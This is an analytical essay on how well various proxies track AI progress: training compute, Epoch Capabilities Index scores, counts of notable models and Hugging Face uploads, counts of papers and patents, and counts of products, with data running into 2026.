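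The second change is that reasoning models use much of their compute when answering questions, and training compute doesn't include this. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before answering uses about ten times the compute on the answer. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that writes out its reasoning and one that answers directly. Epoch AI scores the reasoning version at 145 and the direct version at 139, a gap of about five months of progress at the current pace, although both share the same pretraining. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute on each answer, scored two to three points above the standard GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

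The Rosetta Stone paper estimated from the data that the speed-up began in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so the timing doesn't fit this account neatly. I would not treat the gap as much evidence either way, since the same method also found speed-ups in 38% of simulated series that had none.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow checked whether the disappointment was fair. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their methods differed little, so tmychow used them to estimate how scores change with compute. Extrapolating from GPT-4, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as this relationship predicted, or slightly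 better.

The ECI supports this. GPT-4.5 scored 138 and GPT-4 scored 126, a gain of about 11 points before rounding. The Llama slope predicts 9 points for ten times the compute, which leaves very little for algorithmic progress, though two years of threefold efficiency gains a year should have added another 9. Either GPT-4 was well ahead of its time or the efficiency estimates are too high for models at the frontier. The intervals on the scores are several points wide, so the discrepancy is puzzling but doesn't refute the estimates.

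GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, more than 12 points above GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the figure for either model. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern.

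Epoch thinks OpenAI was short of time. Reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required many slow and expensive experiments, as well as training tasks that OpenAI didn't yet have. Anthropic's models were better at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. This is an inference from public evidence, but it accounts for both the lower compute and the higher score.

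Like GPT-5, Grok 4 ranks differently by training compute than by ECI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most it had estimated for any model. Grok 4 scored 147 on ECI, below GPT-5 and above GPT-4.5. By training compute, Grok 4 ranks first, GPT-4.5 second and GPT-5 third.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most models that set the state of the art used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth, the rate among the most compute-intensive models, would multiply compute more than 50 times over the same period. Tripling the compute should have added only about 4 ECI points, but the best score rose by 24.

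The best defence of compute as a proxy is that it should include all research and development, not just the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Total research compute may well follow capability more closely than final-run compute does. But it is measured for a whole company rather than for each model, and the figures come from press reports of projected spending.

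### The models of 2026

In September 2025 Epoch predicted that the next flagship GPT model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training were running out and OpenAI was adding chips quickly. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 169 on the ECI, but no public figure for its training compute is available to test the prediction.

The available estimates suggest a return to larger runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest training run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It says the run was probably for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and that GPT-5.5 may have used as much. If the estimate is right, the run used about 2.6 times as much compute as Grok 4. That would fit the faster rise in the ECI since late 2025, but so would better reinforcement learning or AI systems that speed up research, and a single outside estimate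 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Spending is easier to observe than training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. It also reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The spending totals include the cost of experiments and of serving customers, so they give only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

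## Counting models

Companies that keep their training compute secret still announce their models, so anyone can count releases. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index counts them using Epoch AI's list of notable models. The total rose from 33 in 2014 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The decline seems at odds with capability gains, which sped up in those last two years.

### What counts as one model

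Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 further training. The rule can hide large gains. V3 scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in December 2024, and R1 scored 140 less than four weeks later, a gain of about a year's progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act treat a modified model as new if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

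Counting each variant of a model separately gives a higher total. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. The ECI data list all three, with scores of 161, 159 and 156. For its main database, Epoch AI prefers to enter only the member of a family that used the most compute. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for contributors, explains that leaving out the smaller members keeps one architecture from being over-represented in the statistics.

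Version numbers are the least reliable unit, because each company numbers its models differently. Google released four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same name between April and September 2025, and they scored between 141 and 143. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 over six months, and their scores rose from 150 to 158. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these versions came from a new training run.

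Adding up counts by category can overstate the number of models, because one model can belong to several categories. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* sorts models by domain, such as language or vision, and counts a model in every domain it belongs to.

These choices greatly affect the total. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives two totals for 2023 in the same chapter, 89 notable models from Epoch and 149 "foundation models" (large, general-purpose models) from a Stanford list. The table adds some other totals for that year.

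| What the count includes | Models in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Notable models from new training runs, with known training compute | 44 |
| Models with an ECI score | 50 |
| Notable models from new training runs | 70 |
| Notable models, AI Index 2024 | 89 |
| Notable models, AI Index 2026 | 119 |
| Foundation models, Stanford's list | 149 |
| Uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | About 321,000 |

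The counts also grow at different rates. Stanford's count of foundation models doubled between 2022 and 2023, from 72 to 149, while the count of notable models grew by 31% on the latest figures.

### How Epoch compiles its list

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page sets out the rules. A model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
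- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it was the best in the world at some task of genuine interest when it came out;
- it is of similar historical importance, or Epoch's staff judge it at least as notable as the rest.

Some of these standards are relative. Once the most expensive training run passes $100 million, the cost threshold rises with it, so a $1 million run that qualified a few years ago no longer does on cost alone. A model can also qualify by being the best at any task with a recognised benchmark, and sometimes at a task without one. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, qualified by comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database. The total therefore counts models that stood out from others of their time in many separate fields, and it need not grow when all models improve.

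Epoch AI finds candidates for its model database in news coverage, company announcements, benchmark results, literature reviews and suggestions. It says an automated web search also looks for new releases every week. Staff try to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. By 13 June 2026 the full database had 3,545 models, with much better coverage of language and vision models since 2018 than of earlier models.

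In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute, roughly a third of GPT-3's total. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Coverage is much better near the frontier, where a model's cost or performance usually qualifies it as notable right away.

### The yearly totals and their revisions

The table compares the totals from the chart of models by access type in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) with those in the 2026 edition. The 2025 total, 95, also matches the sum of the newer report's breakdown by sector.

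| Year of release | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | | 95 |

The model count had also fallen before its latest drop. In the newer figures, it fell by a third in 2018, when GPT-1 came out, and by a quarter in 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

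Most of the recent fall is probably due to reporting lag. The first figure for 2023 was 89, and later editions raised it to 105 and then 119. The first figure for 2024 was 61, and a year later it was 98. The 95 for 2025 is also a first figure, from a copy of the database that HAI took on 12 February 2026, and it is higher than the first figures for 2023 and 2024. If it grows by the same proportion as 2023's did in its first revision, it will reach 112. If it grows by the same proportion as 2024's, it will reach 153.

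Epoch AI found that its count of notable models with known compute had fallen since 2021, but that in a copy of its database from a year before, the decline began even earlier. The apparent start of the decline moved later as the data filled in, so the decline mostly reflects gaps in what researchers have found so far.

Lag doesn't fully explain the drop in 2024, because at the second count that year still had 7% fewer models than 2023 (98 against 105). Epoch has also put more work into its search over time, so the first counts may not be strictly comparable. In late 2023, for example, it was preparing to add 1,000 more systems to the database.

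Changes to the criteria have visibly affected the counts, mostly for older years. Epoch AI's old guide required 1,000 citations, and the current rules require 5,000. The total for 2016 to 2020 fell from 285 to 259 between the two editions of the AI Index, with more than half of that loss in 2018. A higher citation threshold would lower the older totals, since older models are more likely to have qualified as influential papers. It would also delay the entry of recent papers. But Epoch's *Changelog* has no entry for the change, and one answer on its website still says 1,000, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the revision comes from the new rule.

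Secrecy about technical details has little effect on the number of models listed, because a model qualifies through its results, users or reputation. OpenAI no longer publishes the size of its main models, yet it had the most entries in 2025, with 19. Secrecy does reduce counts that need those details, which is why Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable training runs of 2023. A model that its developer never reveals is missing from every list, although Epoch thinks the largest ones usually become public.

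A few firms now produce a larger share of notable models, but their output has offset part of the fall in the total count. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 models of 2025, or 44%, compared with roughly three in ten for the top three firms in the first count for 2024. Stanford HAI suggested in 2025 that larger training runs and more complex technology might be making releases rarer. Yet the first counts of notable models from industry rose from 51 for 2023 to 55 for 2024 and 87 for 2025.

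The first counts dropped because they included fewer university models. Academic models and joint projects with industry made up 36 of the 89 models in the first count for 2023, 5 of 61 for 2024 and 6 of 95 for 2025. Some of this decline is again due to lag, because an academic paper may need years to collect enough citations, as HAI cautions. Some of it must reflect the cost of competing with large companies, but the published totals don't separate the two causes.

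### Extrapolating the total

The revisions matter to anyone who extends the trend. Epoch used three versions of the yearly count of notable models to project how many would pass various compute levels. All three cover models with known training compute.

| Scenario | Assumption | Models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3 or 4 more models each year | 68 |
| Median | 18% growth a year, the average since 2010 | 162 |
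| Aggressive | 25% growth a year, the average from 2010 to 2021 | 310 |

The aggressive version attributes the entire decline since 2021 to lag. The conservative version is a straight line, which fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does. The line scored 59 on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, and the exponential curve scored 71. When Epoch started the data in 2000 instead, the exponential curve fit better, scoring 112 against the line's 124. The choice between 68 models and 162 therefore depends partly on the starting year of the data.

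The two trends also can't both continue indefinitely. Epoch found that the number of notable training runs had grown by 12% a year, while the number with known compute had grown by 18%. If both rates continued from the 2023 counts of 70 and 44, runs with known compute would outnumber all notable runs, which include them, in about 2032.

### Uploads to Hugging Face and GitHub

Counts from open platforms are much higher than counts of notable models. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, lets anyone add to it. The quarterly figures in Stanford HAI's chart add up to about 321,000 new models in 2023, 751,000 in 2024 and 1.18 million in 2025. That is about 2,700 uploads for each notable model in 2023 and more than 12,000 in 2025.

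Growth in uploads slowed from 2.3-fold in 2024 to 1.6-fold in 2025, just after reasoning models had made the ECI rise faster, so uploads did not reflect that acceleration. They might still be a better proxy than notable models, because they more than tripled over a period when AI was improving quickly.

Many uploads are versions of a model already on the site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family relationships among 1.86 million models there. In one of its examples, a base model from IBM has 18 direct descendants. Five are fine-tunes, which are copies trained further on particular data. The other 13 are quantizations, which store the same parameters with less precision so that the model needs less memory. The base model and its descendants count as 19 entries, at least 13 of which added no new ability.

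Nobody knows exactly what share of uploads are derivatives. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site have a parent listed. The others may be original, or their uploaders may have left the field blank.

According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized models for 4%. About two-fifths of downloads therefore go to models made from other models, though the share of uploads that are derived models could be quite different.

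Use is also extremely uneven. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) examined 348,181 model repositories and found that a small number attract most of the activity. HAI reports that the 200 most-downloaded models each week account for about half of downloads, excluding suspect traffic. Most of the other million or more uploads get very few downloads.

GitHub, where programmers share code, has the same problem on a larger scale. HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects there in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011. Users star projects to bookmark them or show approval, and only 206,880 of the projects, under 4%, have ten or more stars. HAI describes most of the others as personal or experimental work. The total also omits projects that Chinese developers host on domestic platforms such as Gitee. An increase in GitHub projects could mean that AI research is speeding up, that more students are taking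 courses, or that coding assistants have made it easier to start a project.

### How many releases set a record

The table counts the entries in Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026 to check how often a new model improves on the best one. The last column gives the number of developers whose best model was within ten points of the record. Ten points is about eight or nine months of progress at the current pace.

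| Year | Releases with a score | New overall records | Best score at the end | Developers within ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 1 | 126 | 6 |
| 2024 | 62 | 6 | 143 | 4 |
| 2025 | 60 | 7 | 155 | 6 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 58 | 4 | 162 | 8 |

Only 18 of the 230 releases set a record, 13 of them from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. Some records were set by tiny margins, such as GPT-5 Pro's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

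The number of releases has little to do with how much the best score rises. The record rose by 16 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025, though the number of releases was almost the same in both years. Up to mid-August 2026, releases ran at about 94 a year, over 50% more than in 2025, while the record still rose at 12 points a year. The record's jumps to 169 and 174 came later, in the autumn.

These totals omit models with too few benchmark results to get a score, and testers probably skip many obscure models. Dating can also shift a model into a different year. For instance, the data list a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo under January 2024.

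### Why frequent releases look like faster progress

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost a year passed before another model beat its score. From February 2024 to June 2026, models set a new record about every seven weeks. The more frequent records could by themselves account for some of the apparent acceleration.

Suppose a company's best internal model starts at a score of zero and improves steadily by one point a month. The company releases its best model at the start of the first year and again six months later, then every month from the start of the second year. The best public score stays flat between releases, so it trails the internal score by an average of three points in the first year and half a point in the second. The average public score therefore rises by 14.5 points, from 3 to 17.5, while the average internal score rises by 12.

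Epoch AI dealt with this in its study of whether capabilities had accelerated. It prepared each set of scores in four ways:

- only the models that set a record on release;
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- the best available score on every day, which stays flat between records;
- a daily score that rises in a straight line from each record to the next.

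The last method removes the distortion. In the invented example, it gives averages of 6 and 18, which is the correct rise of 12. Epoch applied the same idea to its forecast errors. An average over releases gives extra weight to busy months, so Epoch also calculated errors with daily values. It found the same acceleration with all four methods, so more frequent releases can't be its main cause.

A record is the highest of many uncertain scores, and the more models people test, the more likely it is that one of them scores too high by chance. Drawing straight lines between records doesn't correct for this. The intervals on recent ECI scores imply a typical error of about 1.8 points. If two equally good models had independent errors of that size, the higher score would be about one point too high on average. With ten such models, the highest score would be nearly three points too high. The real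 effect is probably smaller, because models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors.

### What model counts do measure

Model counts work better as evidence about the AI industry. For example, the number of developers near the record is a reasonable measure of competition. It fell from six to four in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 pulled away from most rivals, and had risen to eight by August 2026. xAI, Moonshot, Meta and Alibaba have joined the group since the end of 2024. The total number of releases hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so it would not have shown this change in competition.

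The notable list helps show who can still afford to take part. Universities' small share of it is informative even if some of their models are added late. Longer lists, such as the hundreds of models that Chinese developers have registered, mainly show how many organisations have entered the market.

Uploads to Hugging Face are evidence that AI technology and know-how are spreading. The *Atlas* paper reports that people who customised version 1.4 of the image generator Stable Diffusion mostly retrained the whole model. With each later version, more of them used adapters, small sets of extra parameters that take much less compute to train. Methods that need less compute let more people make their own versions, which raises the number of uploads even when the underlying models stay the same.

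## Counting papers and patents

Papers and patents look more promising than model releases as early signs of progress, because researchers often publish a method years before anyone builds a product on it. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, three years before GPT-3. A paper count would be a leading indicator if surges of papers regularly came before gains in capability. Yearly totals have grown enormously since 2010, but the growth slowed in 2024, just as capability sped up.

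### How a paper or patent comes to count as AI

The simplest way to identify AI papers is by the subject labels that authors choose. Many researchers post their work on arXiv, a free server for preprints (papers that have not yet gone through peer review), and file each paper under one or more subjects. For a public forecasting question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) counted a paper as AI if it had any of five labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics.

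Totals depend on how papers are counted. Metaculus (2019), a forecasting site, put the number of AI papers on arXiv for 2019 at 27,050. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) puts the rate that year at 3.8 an hour, or about 33,000, nearly a quarter more. Growth rates can differ even more. Avasthi (2026) wrote in a blog post that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that they only doubled. Contaldi counted every paper listed under cs.AI, including those filed mainly under another category. Avasthi may have counted only papers with cs.AI as their main category, in which case part of the sixfold growth came from authors changing which category they list first.

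Stanford HAI instead uses software to classify English-language publications from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The classifier has about 15,000 computer science topics and works from titles and abstracts. It matches exact topic names, then words with related meanings, and finally drops outliers and adds the broader fields that each topic belongs to. A paper on face recognition can therefore count as AI even if the term never appears in it. By this method, AI made up 41% of all computer science publications in 2024.

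Analysts usually find AI patents by keyword, by the international classification codes that patent offices assign, or both. The results include much more than new AI methods. Denmark's AI patents, for example, are concentrated in energy and wind power. HAI takes its data from a European Patent Office database and counts a patent when an office grants it, often years after the inventor applied.

### The totals beside the capability record

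HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a doubling roughly every eight years. Granted patents grew much faster, from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, doubling in under three years on average. In 2024, growth slowed to 6.3% for publications, from an average of about 9% a year over the previous decade, and to 8.2% for patents, from an average of about 30%.

Yet reasoning models arrived in 2024, and the ECI trend became more than twice as steep that year. Anyone who judged AI by either total would have thought progress was slowing down.

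Some of the slowdown in publications could come from incomplete records. HAI had no country listed for 39% of the 2024 publications, and it thinks this jump reflects changes in the catalogue's coverage. Patent counts lag further, since many patents granted in 2024 were applied for before ChatGPT's release. About three-quarters of the patents granted that year were Chinese, so the world total depends heavily on China's patent policy.

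The arXiv counts have almost no delay and run to September 2026. The table gives Contaldi's growth rates. A paper counts in every category its authors list, so the computer science rows overlap, but the last two rows leave out any paper with a computer science label.

| Papers on arXiv | Yearly trend, January 2022 to November 2025 | January to September 2025, on a year earlier | January to September 2026, on a year earlier |
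|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 47% | 41% | 43% |
| Computation and language | 44% | 21% | 19% |
| Machine learning | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| All computer science | 24% | 24% | 33% |
| Everything outside computer science | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 6% | 44% |

Most research on language models falls under arXiv's computation and language category (cs.CL). Growth in the number of papers there had slowed to about 20% a year by 2025. The best-fitting date for the slowdown is February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models. The number of papers in cs.AI grew at about the same rate in 2026 as in 2025, although the best ECI score rose by 19 points between January and November 2026, compared with 12 in all of 2025.

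The boom in language research in 2022 and 2023 may well have helped produce the reasoning models of 2024. But one episode can't establish that paper counts rise ahead of AI progress, and OpenAI did not publish the training method behind o1, so no one could have learned from the papers that it was coming.

### Papers as a measure of effort

The case for counting papers is that they reflect how much work researchers are putting into a field. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, made this precise with a formula that economists use for factories:

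output = *A* × (computing power)^0.2 × (number of researchers)^0.8

Output can be papers, patents or benchmark results, and *A* is a constant that sets the scale for each. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent 0.2 from American industry data on how research organisations divide their spending between equipment and staff, rather than tuning it to fit the record of AI. Because the exponent is small, output grows much more slowly than computing power. If computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same, output grows by a factor of 2^0.2 every two years and so doubles every ten. Papers and patents did double about every ten years over the long run.

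The formula accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, but as Yule warned, series that rise for decades can match closely even when they are unrelated. The formula's errors are more informative. In the last decade of the data, papers and patents usually fell below its predictions, while measures of AI performance exceeded them. Benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years on Douglas and Verstyuk's index, which combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs.

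Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark index, a closer match than papers. This would be stronger evidence that patents track AI progress if the two had also sped up and slowed down together. Nobody has shown that they did, and the slowdown in patents in 2024 suggests they may not have.

Papers might still show which methods are attracting interest. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a network of 64,000 concepts from more than 100,000 papers, part of a literature they describe as growing exponentially. They tested how well programs could predict which concepts researchers would connect next, and found that carefully chosen features of the network worked better than a purely machine-learned approach. These predictions are useful to someone choosing a research topic, but they don't show whether the new combinations worked.

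Sometimes a capability comes first and research interest follows. In May 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do few-shot learning, which means picking up a task from a handful of examples. Seven months later Metaculus opened a question on how many few-shot learning papers would appear on arXiv from 2020 to the end of 2026, and the forecasters' last estimate was more than 20,000. Researchers had worked on the subject before GPT-3, so not all of those papers can be attributed to it.

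*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing how papers relate to record scores. It links about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the papers behind them and groups the researchers into communities. AI Watch (2021), a European Commission project, reports that groups combining universities and companies seemed the most likely to set records, and that including a very large company such as Google or Microsoft improved the odds. This is evidence about who sets records, but it does not show that records follow a surge of papers. A count that gives every paper the same weight also ignores the difference between these groups and everyone else.

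### Forecasts of paper counts

Forecasters have been very good at predicting paper counts a few months ahead. On Metaculus, the median forecast of 42 people for 2019 was about 27,400 papers, within 2% of the final count of 27,050. However, the question stayed open until the end of October, so they could see most of the year's papers before it closed. For July to September 2020, the average forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative was 10,793 papers, 15 fewer than the actual count.

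A larger set of forecasting questions tests the proxy better because it covers both papers and capability. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell in the range that forecasters had predicted. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters had expected too many papers and too little progress on benchmarks.

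The surprises therefore went in opposite directions. Anyone who lowered their capability forecast because papers were falling short of expectations would have made it less accurate. Prieto points out that preprint counts over about six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field, and that most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. These points weaken the result, but none of the forecasting evidence supports using paper counts as a guide to capability.

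### Why more papers may not mean more progress

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that too many papers can slow a field down for two reasons. Reviewers and readers with too much to read judge new work by its relation to famous papers, so authors stick close to those papers. And when new ideas arrive too quickly, none gets enough attention to spread through the whole field.

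"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) analyzes 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, of which artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest. The ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. Larger fields also have a smaller share of disruptive papers, which later papers tend to cite without citing their predecessors. The share is about 49% in a field with 1,000 new papers a year, 27% with 10,000 and 13% with 100,000.

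They tested whether age explained the pattern, since large fields tend to be older, and found that field size still had an effect. They could not rule out other causes. Citations also measure attention, and a field can make progress while its members keep citing the same classics. A blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), adds that new tools, such as deep learning, still spread quickly if a small laboratory can check that they work.

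The objection is strong for AI. Anyone could compare AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet with the previous year's results, and researchers changed methods quickly even though the field was large. Crowding is probably a bigger problem for ideas that can't be tested quickly. Still, if Chu and Evans are even partly right, doubling the number of papers in a field of this size produces much less than twice the progress.

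### Research that companies keep to themselves

Companies made over 90% of the notable models of 2025, including every one that set an ECI record. But they wrote only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, while universities wrote 68%. Paper counts therefore mostly measure work done outside the laboratories with the best models.

Companies' most influential work also seems to be moving out of public view. They produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024. The drop is probably smaller than it looks. HAI's count of six must leave out papers that companies wrote with other institutions, because Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, and Microsoft to five. Some of the decline may therefore come from more joint work. The 2024 list may also change as recent papers collect more citations.

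Developers have become more secretive about training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and made the code open source for four. A paper about one of those 80 models still adds one to the paper count, even if it leaves out most of what another team would need to repeat the work.

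A paper count leaves out any method that a company never describes, whereas a late paper is eventually counted. If companies make more of the important discoveries and publish fewer of them, the count will grow more slowly than the research.

### Papers written with language models

Since 2023, language models have also made papers easier to write. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated the use of language models in 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024 by tracking shifts in word frequency. Use grew fastest in computer science, and estimates were higher for papers whose first authors posted preprints more often. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that the word "via", which some models often use when they write titles, has become more common in the titles of arXiv papers since 2025.

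*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that 20% of astronomy papers showed traces of a language model in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. A paper counts even if its author used a model only to fix the grammar of one section.

Better grammar does not by itself add papers, and estimates of how much language models increase authors' output are disputed. Contaldi cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues that put the increase at 24% to 89%. Critics replied that the study dated each author's adoption of a language model to the first month when an abstract looked machine-written, which is more likely to be a month when the author posted many papers.

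Contaldi avoided the detection problem by counting only submissions and their authors. From 2022 to 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew at its usual 8% a year, so chatbots had no visible effect. The growth rate jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, two to four months after the release of a group of models that could work on their own for long periods. The number of mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Two-thirds of that growth came from an increase in authors, and the number of single-author papers almost tripled.

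The jump was largest in fields where a researcher can do all the work at a desk. In high-energy physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. Contaldi attributes this to the new tools' ability to carry a research problem through to the end, not only write it up. Some other change in the formal fields could have produced the same pattern, but Contaldi knows of none.

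Contaldi's own paper is a small example. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction. The draft took under four hours, and Contaldi estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

If the explanation is right, the number of mathematics papers was a better sign of AI capability in 2026 than the number of AI papers, which showed no comparable jump. It would be a lagging sign, since it rose only after the models had improved. It also doesn't show how many of the additional papers contain new and correct results. Carelessness has increased. The Next Web reported research finding that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

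The people who run arXiv have responded with a series of restrictions:

- In October 2025 they began to require proof of peer review for computer science review articles and position papers, many of which The Decoder described as little more than annotated bibliographies.
- From 21 January 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time authors needed an endorsement from an established author in their field.
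- CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risked a year's suspension for submitting unchecked output, such as citations to papers that don't exist.
- On 1 October they limited every submitter to two new papers a month.

The last rule followed a record 40,363 submissions in September, almost double the 20,569 two years earlier. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and explained that these submissions had generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi objects that the limit makes the number of papers depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, regardless of the pace of research.

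The preprint server's limit on submissions per author has not held back many papers so far. If it had, the count would be useless as a proxy. Contaldi calculated that fewer than a quarter of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, and only those papers could have run into the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, another record and about 52% more than in October 2025.

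## Counting products and vendors

Most companies that sell AI products today build them on a model that another company trained. The number of these products is the sign of AI progress that the public sees most often, in app stores, at trade fairs and in news about start-ups. Products usually appear after the capabilities they depend on, and their number also changes for reasons unrelated to capability.

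### What makes the count rise

One reason the number of products can grow is that access to a model gets cheaper. GPT-4o was hardly more capable than the original GPT-4 but cost a sixth as much, so a product that would have lost money on the old model could make a profit on the new one.

Funding doesn't always rise as AI improves. According to Stanford HAI, global corporate investment in AI fell by 30% in 2022 and by another 21% in 2023, although ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Investment more than doubled in 2025, to $582 billion.

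Demand depends on what customers have heard of. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020, and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, dates from March 2022. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites research by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas showing that the jump in new AI-related businesses came in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Most of what had changed was that anyone could now type a question into a free website. The number of new businesses jumped when people noticed the capability, some time after it became available.

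Marketing can raise the count by itself, because a company can join it by changing how it describes an existing product.

### Four booms in products

In the 1980s companies sold expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists by engineers. The best known, XCON, picked compatible parts for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, with hundreds of companies. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Each system handled only the narrow problem its rules covered, and none learned from experience. The industry shrank soon afterwards, in a downturn now known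 as an AI winter. Neural networks, which produced most of the later progress, were still mainly an academic subject, so a count of vendors in 1988 would have measured the growth of expert systems instead.

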